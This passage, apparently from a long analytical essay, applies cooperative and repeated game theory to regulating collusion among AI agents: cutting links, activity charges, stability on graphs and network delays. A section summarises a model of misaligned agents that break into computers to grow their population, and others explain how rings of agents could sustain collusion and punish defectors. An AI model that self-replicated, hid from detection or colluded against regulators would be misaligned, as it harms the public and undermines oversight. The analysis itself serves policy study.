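A regulator who cuts links between agents will reduce harmful activity only if those agents benefit from each other's activity. If agents 1 to 6 sell home repairs, agents 7 to 12 sell language lessons, and neither group's calls affect the other's business, then cutting every link between the groups would leave all twelve making as many calls as before.

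### Charging for activity

If cutting links still leaves a loss, a charge on activity can remove it. An agent in a component of size k that pays t per unit chooses x = a + s(k − 1) − t. With h = 20, isolated agents that pay 9 per unit choose 1, which is the best level. The charge moves money from the firms to the public, so it is not itself a loss.

Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, one that makes those who cause a harm bear its cost. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) considers several such taxes on AI.

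The right charge depends on the graph, so the regulator has to know who is coordinating. The charge is 9 for isolated agents, 14 for groups of six and 20 for the complete graph, where the agents account for all their effects on each other and ignore only the outside harm. If the regulator charges 9 because it believes the agents are isolated, but they have secretly formed one component, they choose 12 and the loss is 60.5.

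Charging 20 would be safer in this case, since isolated agents would stop the activity and lose only 0.5 each. But if h = 11, a charge of 11 would also make isolated agents stop, and they would lose 50 each. With no charge, they would have chosen the best level.

A charge also requires someone to measure the activity. Faivre and Cen note that utilities already meter data centres' electricity and water, but that separating AI-related use from the rest is much harder. They also expect some companies to move their computing to places with lower taxes. The twelve agents' calls would be easier to count than their effect on residents, and a tax on electricity would also fall on harmless work. If such problems keep the charge below its ideal level, cutting links can make up some of the difference. With h = 20 and a charge of 9, isolation reduces the loss from 60.5 to 0. *Distributional AGI Safety*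 (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) also combines economic incentives with structural constraints in its proposed markets for AI agents, and adds monitoring and regulation as further layers.

### When agents' activity hurts other agents

Now suppose each unit of activity lowers every other agent's payoff by 0.5, so s = −0.5, and there is no outside harm. Isolated agents still choose 10, because they ignore their effects on each other. Linked agents choose less activity, and on the complete graph they choose 4.5, which is the best level. The loss is 0 on the complete graph and 15.1 per agent in isolation.

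Harm to outsiders does not justify cutting links here. With h = 4, the best level falls to 0.5, and the loss is 8 on the complete graph but 45.1 in isolation. The formula for splits shows that splitting always increases the loss if s is negative and h is zero or more. Fellow agents and outsiders then both want less of the activity, and the agents communicate to arrange that reduction.

So whether cutting links can help depends on the sign of the spillover, that is, on whether more of the activity that harms outsiders benefits or hurts the other agents. If it benefits them, coordination increases the activity, and cutting links helps if the harm to outsiders is large enough. If it hurts them, coordination reduces the activity, and cutting links makes matters worse.

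Price-fixing falls on the first side of this line. When one seller raises its price, some of its customers go to the other sellers, who gain while buyers lose. Eyckmans and Finus describe the same effect for whole cartels, which benefit firms that have not joined. In the four-firm market, the price is 30 above cost when all four collude, 20 with two cartels and 12 when all four compete. The combined loss to buyers and sellers is half the square of this markup, so it falls from 450 to 200 to 72. Only the number of cartels matters in this market, so splitting off one firm reduces the loss as much as dividing the four into pairs. Some loss remains even when all four firms are separate, as it does with h = 20 in the worked model.

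Communication can help when agents draw on a shared pool. If the twelve agents all use one limited supply of computing capacity, each additional request slows down the rest. Agents that can talk may agree to ration themselves. The same link might carry both this agreement and one on prices, and cutting it would end both.

The research literature uses a similar term, "positive externalities", in a different sense, to mean that outsiders gain when other coalitions merge. In the worked model, when two groups of t₁ and t₂ agents merge, each agent outside them gains 2s²t₁t₂, which is positive whether s is positive or negative, because merged groups do more of what helps others and less of what hurts them. Cutting links can therefore help in some games with "positive externalities" in this sense and do damage in others.

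### Agents that would rather stay out

The model has so far assumed that all agents who can coordinate will do so. With s = 1, each agent on the complete graph receives 220.5. Suppose one agent stops cooperating while the other eleven continue. It returns to its own favourite level, 10, still benefits from the spillovers from the others' 20, and receives 270. If its exit made the others stop cooperating too, it would receive only 160. It therefore expects to gain by leaving if it thinks the others are more than 55% likely to keep cooperating.

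Expectations of this kind are central to partition function games. Some definitions of the core assume that all the outsiders split up when a coalition leaves, while others assume that they form one block. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos let the departing coalition attach a probability to each possible grouping.

Eyckmans and Finus use a simpler test, in which a coalition is stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join while everyone else stays put. They note that when mergers benefit outsiders, usually only small coalitions pass. In the worked model, the gain from staying in a group of k agents, compared with leaving it, is

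$$\frac{s^2\,(k-1)(3-k)}{2}.$$

This is positive for a pair, zero for a group of three and negative for any larger group, whatever the sign of s. If agents could leave at will and expected the rest to stay, no group of more than three would last. On the complete graph with h = 11, the loss would then be at most 2 per agent instead of 60.5, so cutting links would gain little. Cutting links brings large gains only when something holds large groups together, such as a binding agreement or the threat of punishment.

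For a shared pool, the same instability is harmful. Funaki and Yamato (1999), in *The core of an economy with a common pool resource*, found that the core is never empty if each coalition is pessimistic about what outsiders will do, but may be empty if coalitions are optimistic. In Kóczy's summary of their result, four or more optimistic players cannot avoid overusing the resource. The worked model is similar. With s = −0.5 and no outside harm, each of the twelve agents receives 10.1 if they all hold back together. An agent that leaves receives 22.5 if the others keep holding back, but loses 5 if they all act separately. Leaving the links in place therefore allows the agents to ration a pool but does not guarantee that they will.

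### When the number of agents can grow

The worked model keeps the number of agents fixed, but *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models a population of misaligned agents that obtain resources, for example by breaking into computers, and use them to add more agents. The population can also grow by recruiting existing agents, as in the message-board incident.

In the model, the population loses a share μ of its N agents in each round. If the agents work separately, each attempt to add agents succeeds with probability q and adds κ agents on average when it does. The expected change per round is N(κq − μ), so the population grows only if q is above μ/κ, whatever its size.

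If the agents collaborate, they make one joint attempt per round, with a probability of success p(N) that rises with their number. Success gives every member the chance to add κ agents, so the expected change is N[κp(N) − μ]. Crawley and Tanaka treat each attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible steps, where going deeper takes exponentially more work but solves a fixed share of the remaining failures. The probability that a joint attempt fails is then

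$$1-p(N)=(1-p_{\text{ref}})\,(N_{\text{ref}}/N)^{\beta},$$

where p<sub>ref</sub> is the success rate of a group of a known size N<sub>ref</sub>, and β measures how much the agents gain from collaborating. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives a critical population:

$$N_{\text{crit}} = N_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{1-p_{\text{ref}}}{1-\mu/\kappa}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Populations below a critical size shrink and those above it grow, although no individual agent has become more capable. In the main example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, growth requires a 20% success rate, and β is 0.035, which puts the critical size at about 463 agents. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see the population shrink and might wrongly conclude that any number would be safe.

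After links are cut, the formula applies to each group separately. A single group of 1,000 agents succeeds about 22% of the time, so it grows. Splitting it in half would not stop the growth, because each group of 500 is still above the threshold. Ten groups of 100 would each succeed only about 16% of the time, so we would expect all ten to shrink. Splits may therefore do nothing until the groups fall below the critical size, whereas in the activity model with h = 11 the first even split removes most of the loss. If q is above μ/κ, agents working alone can sustain growth, and no division will stop it.

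The equation describes average growth and leaves out luck. Ten groups make ten attempts per round, and at least one succeeds in about 82% of rounds, compared with 22% for the single large group. Each success adds only to the group that achieved it, so the total still shrinks on average, but a run of successes could take one group past 463.

Several of the model's assumptions affect the value of dividing agents. It holds the mix of agents fixed and assumes that computers to break into never become scarce. It also assumes that each agent's risk of loss doesn't depend on the size of the population. Crawley and Tanaka mention that larger populations might be easier to detect. If so, breaking up a population could help its members hide.

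Dividing agents can also backfire when congestion makes large groups less productive. In one variant, a group's useful work peaks at 1,500 members and then falls, and only populations between about 761 and 2,610 grow. Crawley and Tanaka point out that this applies only if congestion is unavoidable. If the agents can divide into independent groups, their useful work levels off instead of falling. A regulator could accidentally make that division for them by splitting a congested group of 3,000, which would otherwise shrink, into two separate groups of 1,500 that would both grow.

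Crawley and Tanaka present this as a toy theory and do not claim that any existing population is near its threshold. The most relevant data they found are OpenAI's published results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on SEC-Bench Pro, a test of whether agents can exploit known software flaws. The fitted β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069 across different settings for how long the model reasons. With the other numbers in the main example unchanged, that range puts the critical population between about 88 and 1,780, so a regulator trying to keep groups of agents below the threshold would not yet know how small to make them.

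## Why a sparse but connected graph can make a coalition more stable

Cutting links can also help the colluders. A ring of colluders breaks up when some of its members could do better as a separate group, but those members must be able to talk to each other to leave together. With fewer links, fewer groups can do that. A complete graph, a star and a path all connect the whole ring of twelve agents, but they differ in how many groups of two or more can form. The complete graph allows 4,083. The star allows 2,047, because a group must include the hub to be connected. The path allows only 66, because a group must be an unbroken stretch of agents.

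On a graph, a division of the total is stable, or in the core, if no connected group could make more by leaving. Disconnected groups add no further conditions, because each of their connected parts must already receive at least its own worth.

### Three agents and a majority

Suppose that any two of three agents can rig a contract and gain 1, and that all three together also gain 1. On the complete graph the core is empty, for the same reason as in the first bid-rigging example. Each of the three pairs needs at least 1 to stay, which makes 3 in total, but their payoffs add up to only 2 because each agent is counted in two pairs. If agents 1 and 2 take half each, agent 3 can offer agent 2 a share of 0.6 and keep 0.4. Agent 1 can then offer agent 3 half, and the bidding can continue indefinitely. Demange (2024), in *Stable outcomes in simple cooperative games*, traces the same instability in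 majority voting to the combination of every pair's power to block any outcome and the voters' conflicting preferences.

Removing the link 1-3 leaves the path 1-2-3, so agents 1 and 3 can no longer leave as a pair. Agents 1 and 2 must still receive a total of 1, which leaves nothing for agent 3. By the same argument, agents 2 and 3 must receive a total of 1, which leaves nothing for agent 1. The only division in the core is (0, 1, 0). Removing the link has made the coalition stable, but has not stopped it from rigging the contract.

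This stability is fragile, because agents 1 and 3 gain nothing by taking part and even a small risk of a fine would keep them out. The earlier bid-rigging ring, in which the pairs could make 80, 70 and 60 and all three agents 90, is more stable. Without the link 1-3, a split is stable if agent 1 receives between 0 and 30, agent 3 between 0 and 10, and agent 2 the rest. A split of 20, 65 and 5, for example, gives every agent something and no connected pair a reason to leave. Removing the link therefore helps to secure a gain of 90 for a ring that might otherwise have shrunk to a pair making 80.

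### Every tree has a stable division

*Strongly Balanced Cooperative Games* (Le Breton, Owen and Weber, 1992) proves that a game on a graph without loops always has a stable outcome, whatever the graph's connected groups are worth. If the game is also superadditive and the graph is a tree, that outcome can include everyone. *On Group Stability in Hierarchies and Networks* (Demange, 2004) offers this as a reason hierarchies are so common, since they limit which subgroups can block a decision.

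A stable division on a tree is easy to construct. Any agent can serve as the root, and each agent then heads a branch made up of itself and all the agents whose route to the root passes through it. Each agent receives the worth of its branch minus the worths of the branches directly below it, so the members of every branch together receive exactly that branch's worth.

To see that no connected group S gains by leaving, let B be the branch headed by the member of S nearest the root. B consists of S and any smaller branches that hang from S. S therefore receives v(B) minus the worths of those smaller branches, which is at least v(S) because v is superadditive.

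In the bid-rigging ring on the path, taking agent 1 as the root gives agents 1, 2 and 3 payoffs of (30, 60, 0). The other two roots give (0, 90, 0) and (0, 80, 10). *Average Tree Solution and Subcore for Acyclic Graph Games* (Talman and Yamamoto, 2008) studies the average over all roots, which is also stable and is about (10, 77, 3) here.

They also show that the Myerson value can fall outside the core, even on a tree. In the majority game on the path, it gives the agents 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Agents 1 and 2 together get 5/6 but could make 1 by leaving the coalition. A tree guarantees that a stable division exists, but a colluding ring that shares the gain from each link equally may not choose it. For the division to be stable, the broker, who already gets the largest share under Myerson's rule, would have to get even more.

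The guarantee no longer holds once the graph has a loop. Le Breton and colleagues consider a loop of k agents and the k groups formed by leaving out one agent at a time. Suppose each group can make 1, and all k agents together also make 1. Since each agent belongs to k − 1 of the groups, giving every group at least the 1 it could make alone would require a total of k/(k − 1), which is more than the 1 available. A loop makes instability possible, but not certain. In the game where any two agents gain 6 and all three gain 12, giving each agent 4 is stable even on the complete graph, since a pair receives 8 and could make only 6 alone. A regulator could not count on breaking up that coalition by restoring links.

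### What it costs to hold a ring together

If a ring has no stable division, an outsider who profits from the collusion could pay its members to stay. *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (Bachrach et al., 2009) defines the cost of stability as the smallest outside payment that keeps everyone together. In the majority game on the complete graph it is 0.5, which raises the total from 1 to 1.5, enough to give each of the three agents 0.5. In the bid-rigging ring it is 15, because satisfying all three pairs takes 105 and the ring makes 90. Cutting any one link reduces this cost to zero, so the regulator would in effect be giving the ring the stability that a sponsor would otherwise have to pay for.

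*Bounding the Cost of Stability in Games over Interaction Networks* (Meir, Zick and colleagues, 2013) relates this cost to treewidth, which measures how far a graph is from being a tree. Treewidth is 1 for a tree, 2 for a single loop and n − 1 for a complete graph of n agents. To calculate it, one groups the agents into overlapping sets and arranges the sets in a tree. Both ends of every link must share a set, and the sets containing any one agent must be connected within the tree. The treewidth is the size of the largest set minus one, in the grouping that makes this number smallest.

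If the treewidth is k, paying the agents a total of at most k + 1 times what they can make together is enough to stabilise the game. When k is 2 or more, no smaller multiple is enough for every game, whereas for trees the agents' own earnings are always enough. An earlier version of the paper, *Bounding the Cost of Stability in Games with Restricted Interaction*, includes a short proof for superadditive games in which every group is worth 0 or 1. Any two groups worth 1 must share a member, or together they would be worth at least 2. One of the sets in the cover must then contain a member of every such group. That set has at most k + 1 members, and paying each of them 1 gives every group at least what it could make by leaving.

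The number of links per agent does not limit the cost of stability in this way. Meir and colleagues disproved an earlier conjecture that it would by constructing a graph on which no agent has more than six links but the cost of stability can be arbitrarily many times the agents' earnings. A cap on links per agent would therefore be of little help to the regulator in predicting whether a ring will last.

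### Rings whose members gain when others collude

These results assume that a group's worth does not depend on what the remaining agents do, which is untrue of price-fixing. *On the Stability of Hierarchies in Games with Externalities* (Currarini, 2003) shows that trees also guarantee stability in games where mergers hurt outsiders. When mergers help outsiders, as they do in price-fixing, trees no longer guarantee stability, but they are still the most stable graphs.

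In the four-firm market, a path is closer to stability than a complete graph, though neither is stable. All four firms together earn 900. Suppose a firm thinking of leaving expects the others to keep colluding as far as their links allow. On the path, an end firm that left would face a cartel of the other three and earn 400, while a middle firm that left would face a pair and a lone firm and earn 225. Keeping all four would therefore take 1,250, which is more than they earn together. On the complete graph, any firm could earn 400 by leaving, so keeping all four would take 1,600.

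Stability also depends on how leavers expect the others to respond. If each leaver expected the other three to start competing, it would expect to earn only 144 by leaving, and an equal split of 225 each would be stable on any connected graph. More generally, *Group Stability of Hierarchies in Games With Spillovers* proves that the guarantee for trees holds under all spillovers if leavers expect the worst response from those who stay.

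### When agents choose their own links

So far the regulator has decided which links exist, but agents may decline to use links they are allowed to have. In Aumann and Myerson's 1988 model, pairs of players receive offers to form a link, in an order everyone knows. A link forms if both accept, and no one can remove it afterwards. The offers repeat until a full round passes with no new link, and the players then receive their Myerson values on the final graph.

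Take their game in which any pair makes 60 and all three players make 72. The possible outcomes are as follows.

| Links | Payoffs to 1, 2, 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1-2 | 30, 30, 0 | 60 |
| 1-2, 2-3 | 14, 44, 14 | 72 |
| 1-2, 2-3, 1-3 | 24, 24, 24 | 72 |

Once agents 1 and 2 have linked, agent 2 could at first raise its payoff from 30 to 44 by also linking to agent 3. But agents 1 and 3 could then each raise their payoff from 14 to 24 by linking to each other, which would reduce agent 2's payoff to 24. Agent 2 foresees this and refuses to link to agent 3, and agent 1 refuses for the same reason. Only one link forms, so the ring forgoes a gain of 12.

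If the regulator bans the link 1-3, agent 2 can safely link to both of the others, because they can no longer link to each other. The path forms, agent 2 gets 44, and the ban has enlarged the collusion, raising the total from 60 to 72. On these payoffs agents 1 and 2 together get 58, which gives them a reason to leave because they could make 60 without agent 3. A split of 12, 48 and 12 would remove that reason.

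The argument depends on foresight and permanent links. *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks* (Jackson and Wolinsky, 1996) uses a simpler test, which counts a graph as stable if no agent gains by cutting one of its links and no two agents gain by adding one. Only the complete graph passes that test in this game, so agents that look one step ahead would reach 72 without any ban, and the regulator's ban would change only how they divide it.

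Agents with foresight may also settle on a graph that connects everyone but lacks some links. Feinberg (1998), in *An Incomplete Cooperation Structure for a Voting Game Can Be Strategically Stable*, constructs a parliament of eight parties with 5, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 4 and 1 seats, where a coalition needs 12 of the 19 seats to govern. His graph has 20 of the 28 possible links. Any new link would at first benefit both parties it joins, but it would lead to further links until power was divided as on the complete graph. Parties 4, 5 and 6 would gain from this, but they are already linked to each other. Each of the eight missing links needs the consent of at least one party that would end up with less power, so none forms, whatever the order of the offers.

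The losses that the parties avoid are small. The largest party's share of power, for example, would fall from 123/420 to 122/420. Feinberg also leaves open whether parties that begin with no links would ever form such a graph. Still, the example shows that two parties can refuse to deal directly and yet govern together through a third, so a missing link doesn't necessarily mean that they aren't cooperating.

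### Do AI agents meet the conditions?

The core, like Myerson's model, assumes that agreements bind, for the ring and for any group that leaves it. An agent that can break its word could instead stay in the ring, accept its share and undercut the others at the next auction. A stable division doesn't prevent this, so the ring also needs a way to punish cheating.

Side payments are easier to arrange. The twelve agents buy supplies, so one could pay another by accepting an inflated price. An agent with no authority to spend could not do this. A ring might take turns winning contracts instead, but that again relies on members keeping their promises.

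Part of the result for trees still holds without payments. *Hedonic Games with Graph-Restricted Communication* (Igarashi and Elkind, 2016) studies agents that prefer some coalitions to others and have no money to divide. A stable outcome is again guaranteed to exist exactly when the graph has no loops, but it may consist of several separate groups. In one of the paper's examples, a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing party form a path, and in the stable outcome the left-wing and centrist parties join forces without the right-wing party. Side payments matter to a large ring because they can keep in members who would otherwise prefer a smaller one.

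Agents would also have to find the stable arrangement. If they can make payments and the graph is a tree, the branch method needs only one worth per agent. Without payments, the task can be very hard even on a star. Igarashi and Elkind show that a method that always solved it quickly would prove that P = NP. Twelve agents can simply check every connected group, but the difficulty could be an obstacle for thousands of agents around a single hub.

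Agents may also have difficulty knowing what each group could earn, though perhaps less than it seems. *Learning Cooperative Games* (Balcan, Procaccia and Zick, 2015) shows that a modest random sample of groups and their worths is enough to find a division that will probably satisfy most groups, as long as the groups that later consider leaving resemble those in the sample. Agents that had watched many past deals could use such a method.

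Aumann and Myerson's model needs stronger assumptions than any of these results. It assumes that players foresee long chains of responses, expect Myerson's division at the end, and cannot close a channel once they have opened it. But a deployed agent can usually close a channel by not replying. The model is therefore more useful as evidence that banning one link can backfire than as a forecast of which links AI agents will form.

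### What the regulator should measure

Graphs can be compared directly using the rigging scheme that needs at least seven of the twelve agents and gains 66 for any group that large.

| Graph | Links | Total gain | Outside payment needed to keep all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 66 | 66 | 47.1 |
| Two complete groups of six | 30 | 0 | no gain to share |
| Single loop | 12 | 66 | 47.1 |
| Path | 11 | 66 | 0 |
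| Star | 11 | 66 | 0 |

The number of links does not predict either column. A loop with 12 links is as unstable as the complete graph with 66, because in both graphs each agent belongs to the same number of the seven-agent groups that could leave together. Removing one link turns the loop into a path, on which every connected group of seven includes agents 6 and 7. If those two receive the whole payoff of 66, no one can gain by leaving. The only graph that prevents the rigging has 30 links, nearly three times as many as the path or the star.

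The city also saves nothing from the instability of the complete graph, because seven agents who desert the other five still gain 66 at the city's expense. The regulator should therefore check whether its cuts have disconnected the graph and how many agents are in the largest remaining component.

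## How delays in a network affect the punishment of defectors

Without binding agreements, a ring has to make cheating unprofitable, which it can do if its members deal with each other repeatedly. An agent that undercuts the others gains today, but they can respond by competing with it from then on. Each agent keeps to the arrangement as long as the later loss outweighs the immediate gain. The others can retaliate only once they know about the defection, so cutting links might protect the public by slowing the spread of that information.

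### How long retaliation can wait

The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much agents care about the future. A profit of 1 in the next round is worth δ today, a profit of 1 in the round after that is worth δ², and so on.

Suppose that each agent earns 1 per round while all of them collude, 2 if it defects while the others still collude, and 0 once they compete. Any defection leads to permanent competition, a strategy known as grim trigger. An agent that always colludes earns 1 + δ + δ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − δ). If the others take d rounds to retaliate, a defector earns 2 in each of those rounds and nothing afterwards, which is worth 2(1 − δ<sup>d</sup>)/(1 − δ). Colluding is at least as good as defecting if

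$$1\ \ge\ 2(1-\delta^{d}),\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \delta^{d}\ \ge\ \tfrac12.$$

If retaliation comes in the next round, δ must be at least 0.5. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare derive the same threshold for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if neither defects than if both do.

If news of a defection travels one link per round and the defector keeps earning 2 until the news has reached everyone, the delay d is the distance, in links, from the defector to the farthest agent. Every agent has to be willing to collude, so the diameter, which is the longest distance between any two agents, determines the threshold for the ring.

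| Graph of twelve agents | Diameter | Smallest δ if the defector earns 2 until all retaliate | Smallest δ if each retaliation hurts equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Star | 2 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Single loop | 6 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Path | 11 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

In the last column, the defector loses one eleventh of its profit each time another agent starts to retaliate. Collusion then holds if the average of δ^d over the other agents is at least 1/2, where d is each agent's distance from the defector.

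In Myerson's model, reducing the complete graph to a star does not weaken the ring. When punishment is delayed, the same change raises the discount factor δ required to sustain collusion from 0.50 to 0.71, so removing links can weaken a ring even if everyone stays connected.

Delays may matter much less if the first few retaliators cause most of the defector's loss. In an example from *Repeated Games Played in a Network* (Kinateder, 2006), an agent earns 3 per round if everyone cooperates and 4 if it alone defects. Its profit drops to 2 as soon as one other agent retaliates, and to 1 when all have. If the farthest agent is d links away, cooperation requires a discount factor δ that satisfies 2δ + δ<sup>d</sup> ≥ 1. The minimum δ is 1/3 on the complete graph and 0.414 for the outer agents of a star, and it never exceeds 1/2, however long the network is.

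Kinateder also compares two graphs of six agents. One has 7 links, two triangles and a diameter of 3, and the other has 9 links, no triangles and a diameter of 2. In Kinateder's model, the second graph supports cooperation more easily because news crosses it faster. Many studies of cooperation in networks would suggest the opposite, because agents in a triangle can all watch each other.

### Why delay rarely stops fast agents

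If agents interact every hour and discount the future by 5% a year, δ is about 0.99999, far above the 0.94 that a path requires. Retaliation could then come 14 years late and still deter a defection. If a defector could take the whole market from its eleven rivals and earn 12 per round instead of 1, the condition would become δ<sup>d</sup> ≥ 11/12, and retaliation could come 21 months late and still deter it.

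As well as interest, δ should include the risk that the ring ends because a firm replaces its agent or leaves the market. Ignoring interest, a ring on the path fails if the chance of ending is above about 6% per round, compared with 29% on the star and 50% on the complete graph. With hourly rounds, a 6% chance means the ring would last about 16 hours on average, and few rings worth a regulator's attention would be that short-lived.

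Delay protects the city only if messages are slow compared with the dealings they are about. Suppose the city awards one contract a year, so that δ is about 0.95 at a 5% discount rate and 0.91 at 10%. If messages moved as slowly as contracts, a ring on a path would only just hold at the lower rate and would fail at the higher one. But agents could relay a warning along all eleven links long before the next auction, which would reduce d to 1.

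Cutting links might also reduce how much agents cooperate without stopping them altogether. Wolitzky (2012), in *Cooperation with Network Monitoring*, studies agents that each choose a level of cooperation x, which costs them x and gives every other agent a benefit f(x). On a fixed graph, the most that agent i will contribute is

$$x_i=\sum_{j\ne i}\delta^{\,d(i,j)}f(x_j),$$

where d(i,j) is the distance between i and j. If agent i shirks, agent j finds out and stops contributing after d(i,j) rounds, so distant agents exert less pressure. Wolitzky proves that adding a link never lowers any agent's maximum.

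The formula also shows that removing links reduces cooperation less when agents are more patient. If f(x) is the square root of x, as in one of Wolitzky's examples, a regulator who reduces the complete graph of twelve agents to a single loop lowers maximum cooperation by 87% when δ is 0.5, by 36% when δ is 0.9, and by only 4% when δ is 0.99.

### Two firms with agents in many places

These calculations assume that the game has no fixed end. *Cooperation Under Network-Constrained Communication* (Mordo, Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) studies a game with a fixed end. Two players each deploy an agent at each of n locations. The locations become active one at a time, in random order, and the two agents at the active location choose whether to cooperate. Each gets c if both cooperate and a if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets b and the cooperator gets nothing, with b > c > a >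 0.

In the paper's example, two vendors' security programs on a network of servers can share data about threats or withhold it. Two retailers that both have a pricing agent in each of n cities could face a similar choice about whether to undercut each other.

Each location is active only once, so an agent cannot retaliate where the other player cheated it. Instead it sends an alarm, and its owner's agents elsewhere defect once the alarm reaches them. Let τ be the network's diameter measured in rounds of delay, so that an alarm reaches every location within τ rounds. The player that defects first can collect b at most τ + 1 times, and gets a after that. Agents know which location is active and which messages they have received, but not how many rounds remain, so the calculation averages over every round in which a defection could begin. Full cooperation is an equilibrium if

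$$b-c\ \le\ (c-a)\cdot\frac{(n-\tau)(n-\tau-1)}{(2n-\tau)(\tau+1)}.$$

On the left is the extra profit from cheating once. On the right is the loss per round under punishment, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the network. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it assumes that every alarm takes the longest possible time. With a delay of one round per link, the factor takes these values:

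| Network of locations | Factor with 12 locations | Factor with 100 locations |
|---|---|---|
| Instant messages | 5.5 | 49.5 |
| Complete | 2.4 | 24.4 |
| Star | 1.4 | 16.0 |
| Single loop | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Path | 0 | 0 |

The factor is (n − 1)/2 when messages are instant, so each extra location strengthens the deterrent. The factor is zero on a path, because an alarm can take the whole game to arrive. If the delay grows in proportion to the number of locations, as on a loop, the factor levels off, approaching 1/3 for large loops.

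Mordo and colleagues also consider scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have a large share of the links, as in many online systems. The diameter of these networks grows more slowly than the number of locations, so the factor, roughly n/(2(τ + 1)), keeps growing and cooperation becomes easier as the system expands.

For the two retailers, the alarm only has to reach the cheated firm's own agents. A regulator that cut every link between the rival firms would leave this form of punishment intact. To weaken it, the regulator would have to slow communication inside each firm, which would be much harder to justify.

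### Why a second route matters

So far we have assumed that every agent passes on the news truthfully, but a defector has an obvious reason not to. *Communication with tokens in repeated games on networks* (Wolitzky, 2015) illustrates this with three agents on the path 1-2-3. Agents 1 and 3 want to keep agent 2 honest by agreeing that if it cheats one of them, the other will punish it. But if agent 2 cheats agent 1, agent 3 can hear about it only from agent 2.

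A second route from agent 1 to agent 3 would solve this. In general, the graph must be 2-connected, meaning that it stays connected if it loses any one agent. In a graph of three or more agents, this is equivalent to every two agents lying on a common loop. News can then travel around the loop in either direction, so no single agent can block it. Loops and complete graphs are 2-connected, but paths and stars of three or more agents are not, because removing a middle agent or the hub separates the rest.

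Several theorems depend on this condition. Most are folk theorems, which show that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Collusive profits are usually among these payoffs.

- Renault and Tomala (1998), in *Repeated proximity games*, consider players who see only their neighbours' moves. They prove that a folk theorem holds for every payoff function if and only if the graph is 2-connected. Their players do not discount the future, so they can spend many rounds signalling through their moves at no cost.
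- Laclau (2012), in *Local Communication in Repeated Games with Local Monitoring*, adds discounting and messages between neighbours, and requires that players are willing to carry out the punishments. With four players, the condition is again that the graph is 2-connected.
- Benso (2025), in *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, extends this to any number of players. Players can address different messages to different groups of neighbours, and the payoffs must leave room to reward or punish players separately.
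- Wolitzky's 2015 paper fixes δ and asks when messages between neighbours can sustain every outcome that public information could. This is guaranteed if and only if the graph is 2-connected. The paper assumes that neighbours deal in pairs and that each pair has an equilibrium in which both receive their harshest punishment.

Benso's proof shows how agents could use the second route. When an agent defects, its neighbours report its name and the round of the defection, and the other agents pass the report on. Every message includes a new random number. An agent that catches a neighbour lying broadcasts the liar's name and the number from the false message. Agents that did not receive that message could only guess the number. On a loop of twelve agents, the exchange takes 189 rounds, or about eight days at one round per hour. By the simple condition above, a delay that long requires a δ of at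 least 0.996, which agents that interact hourly would easily exceed.

Cutting one link of a loop therefore has opposite effects depending on whether agreements are binding. The resulting path guarantees that a superadditive game has a stable division of the gains if agreements are binding, but otherwise it lets the agents in the middle control what the others hear.

However, the theorems show only that some payoffs in some games cannot be achieved on paths and stars, not that collusion fails on every such graph. Nava's (2015) survey of this literature, *Repeated Games and Networks*, finds that the network usually doesn't matter for enforcing cooperation if players interact often enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, agents can punish defectors without sending messages. An agent that sees a neighbour defect can start defecting too. Its other neighbours see that and do the same, so punishment spreads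 along any connected graph.

Agents also do not need a second route if they have evidence that an intermediary cannot forge. Wolitzky uses tokens, which agents can pass on only if they hold them. In the three-agent example, agents 1 and 3 start with tokens and agent 2 has none, so agent 2 must obtain tokens from one of them to convince the other that it has behaved well. With suitable transfers, tokens can replace public information on any connected graph. Wolitzky notes that unforgeable signatures would make this even easier. Software agents can sign messages easily, so a regulator should not count on an untrustworthy hub to undermine a collusive ring.

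### Who reports and who punishes

A reliable channel doesn't help if agents prefer to keep quiet. Nava describes a model by Ali and Miller in which agents permanently shun anyone who has defected. An agent that learns of many defections knows that few partners remain to punish anyone. If it shares the news with a partner, the two have to scale back to dealings they could sustain on their own. The agent does better by hiding the news and cheating that partner on the old, larger terms. Permanent exclusion therefore supports no more cooperation than separate deals between pairs. Excluding defectors only for a time can restore honest reporting, if agents are patient enough or the group is large enough.

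Patience can also make an agent reluctant to punish. The hub of a star network may have to treat all its neighbours alike, for example by charging them the same price. If one neighbour defects, retaliation would end the hub's cooperation with all the others, so a patient hub may prefer to overlook the defection. Nava and Piccione, whose work the survey covers, solve this problem by limiting the length of punishments, and show that sufficiently patient agents can then sustain efficient cooperation even if each knows only its own neighbours.

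Agents may also not know whom to punish. In *Communication in Repeated Network Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, Laclau (2012) studies players who can message everyone but observe only their own payoffs. Two players are linked if their actions affect each other's payoffs, and any defection changes the payoffs of all the defector's neighbours. A folk theorem holds if and only if any two players differ in at least one neighbour, not counting each other. If agent 1 suspects agent 2 or agent 3, it needs someone affected by only one of them to report whether their payoff changed. The condition fails on a complete graph, where every defection affects everyone else, and holds on a loop of five or more players. Banning messages would not change this graph, because it depends on which firms compete with each other.

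### When everyone can see the price

Most of these results assume that agents learn of a defection only through the network. Wolitzky (2012) acknowledges that this is a very strong assumption, since people can often observe something about the overall outcome directly. For example, in Green and Porter's model of collusion, which Laclau cites, all firms observe the market price.

If each firm's prices are public, as in many experiments with pricing algorithms, every rival sees a price cut at once, so the delay is one round on any graph, even one with no links. The same is true of bid-rigging if the city publishes each bid and the bidder's name. Links matter for detecting defections mainly when deals are private, as with negotiated discounts or bids that the buyer keeps secret.

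When the twelve agents' prices are public, removing all 66 links would leave the threshold for δ at 0.50, the same as on the complete graph. The agents could still punish a price cut, but they would have to settle on a collusive price without discussing it.

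## Collusion without a communication link

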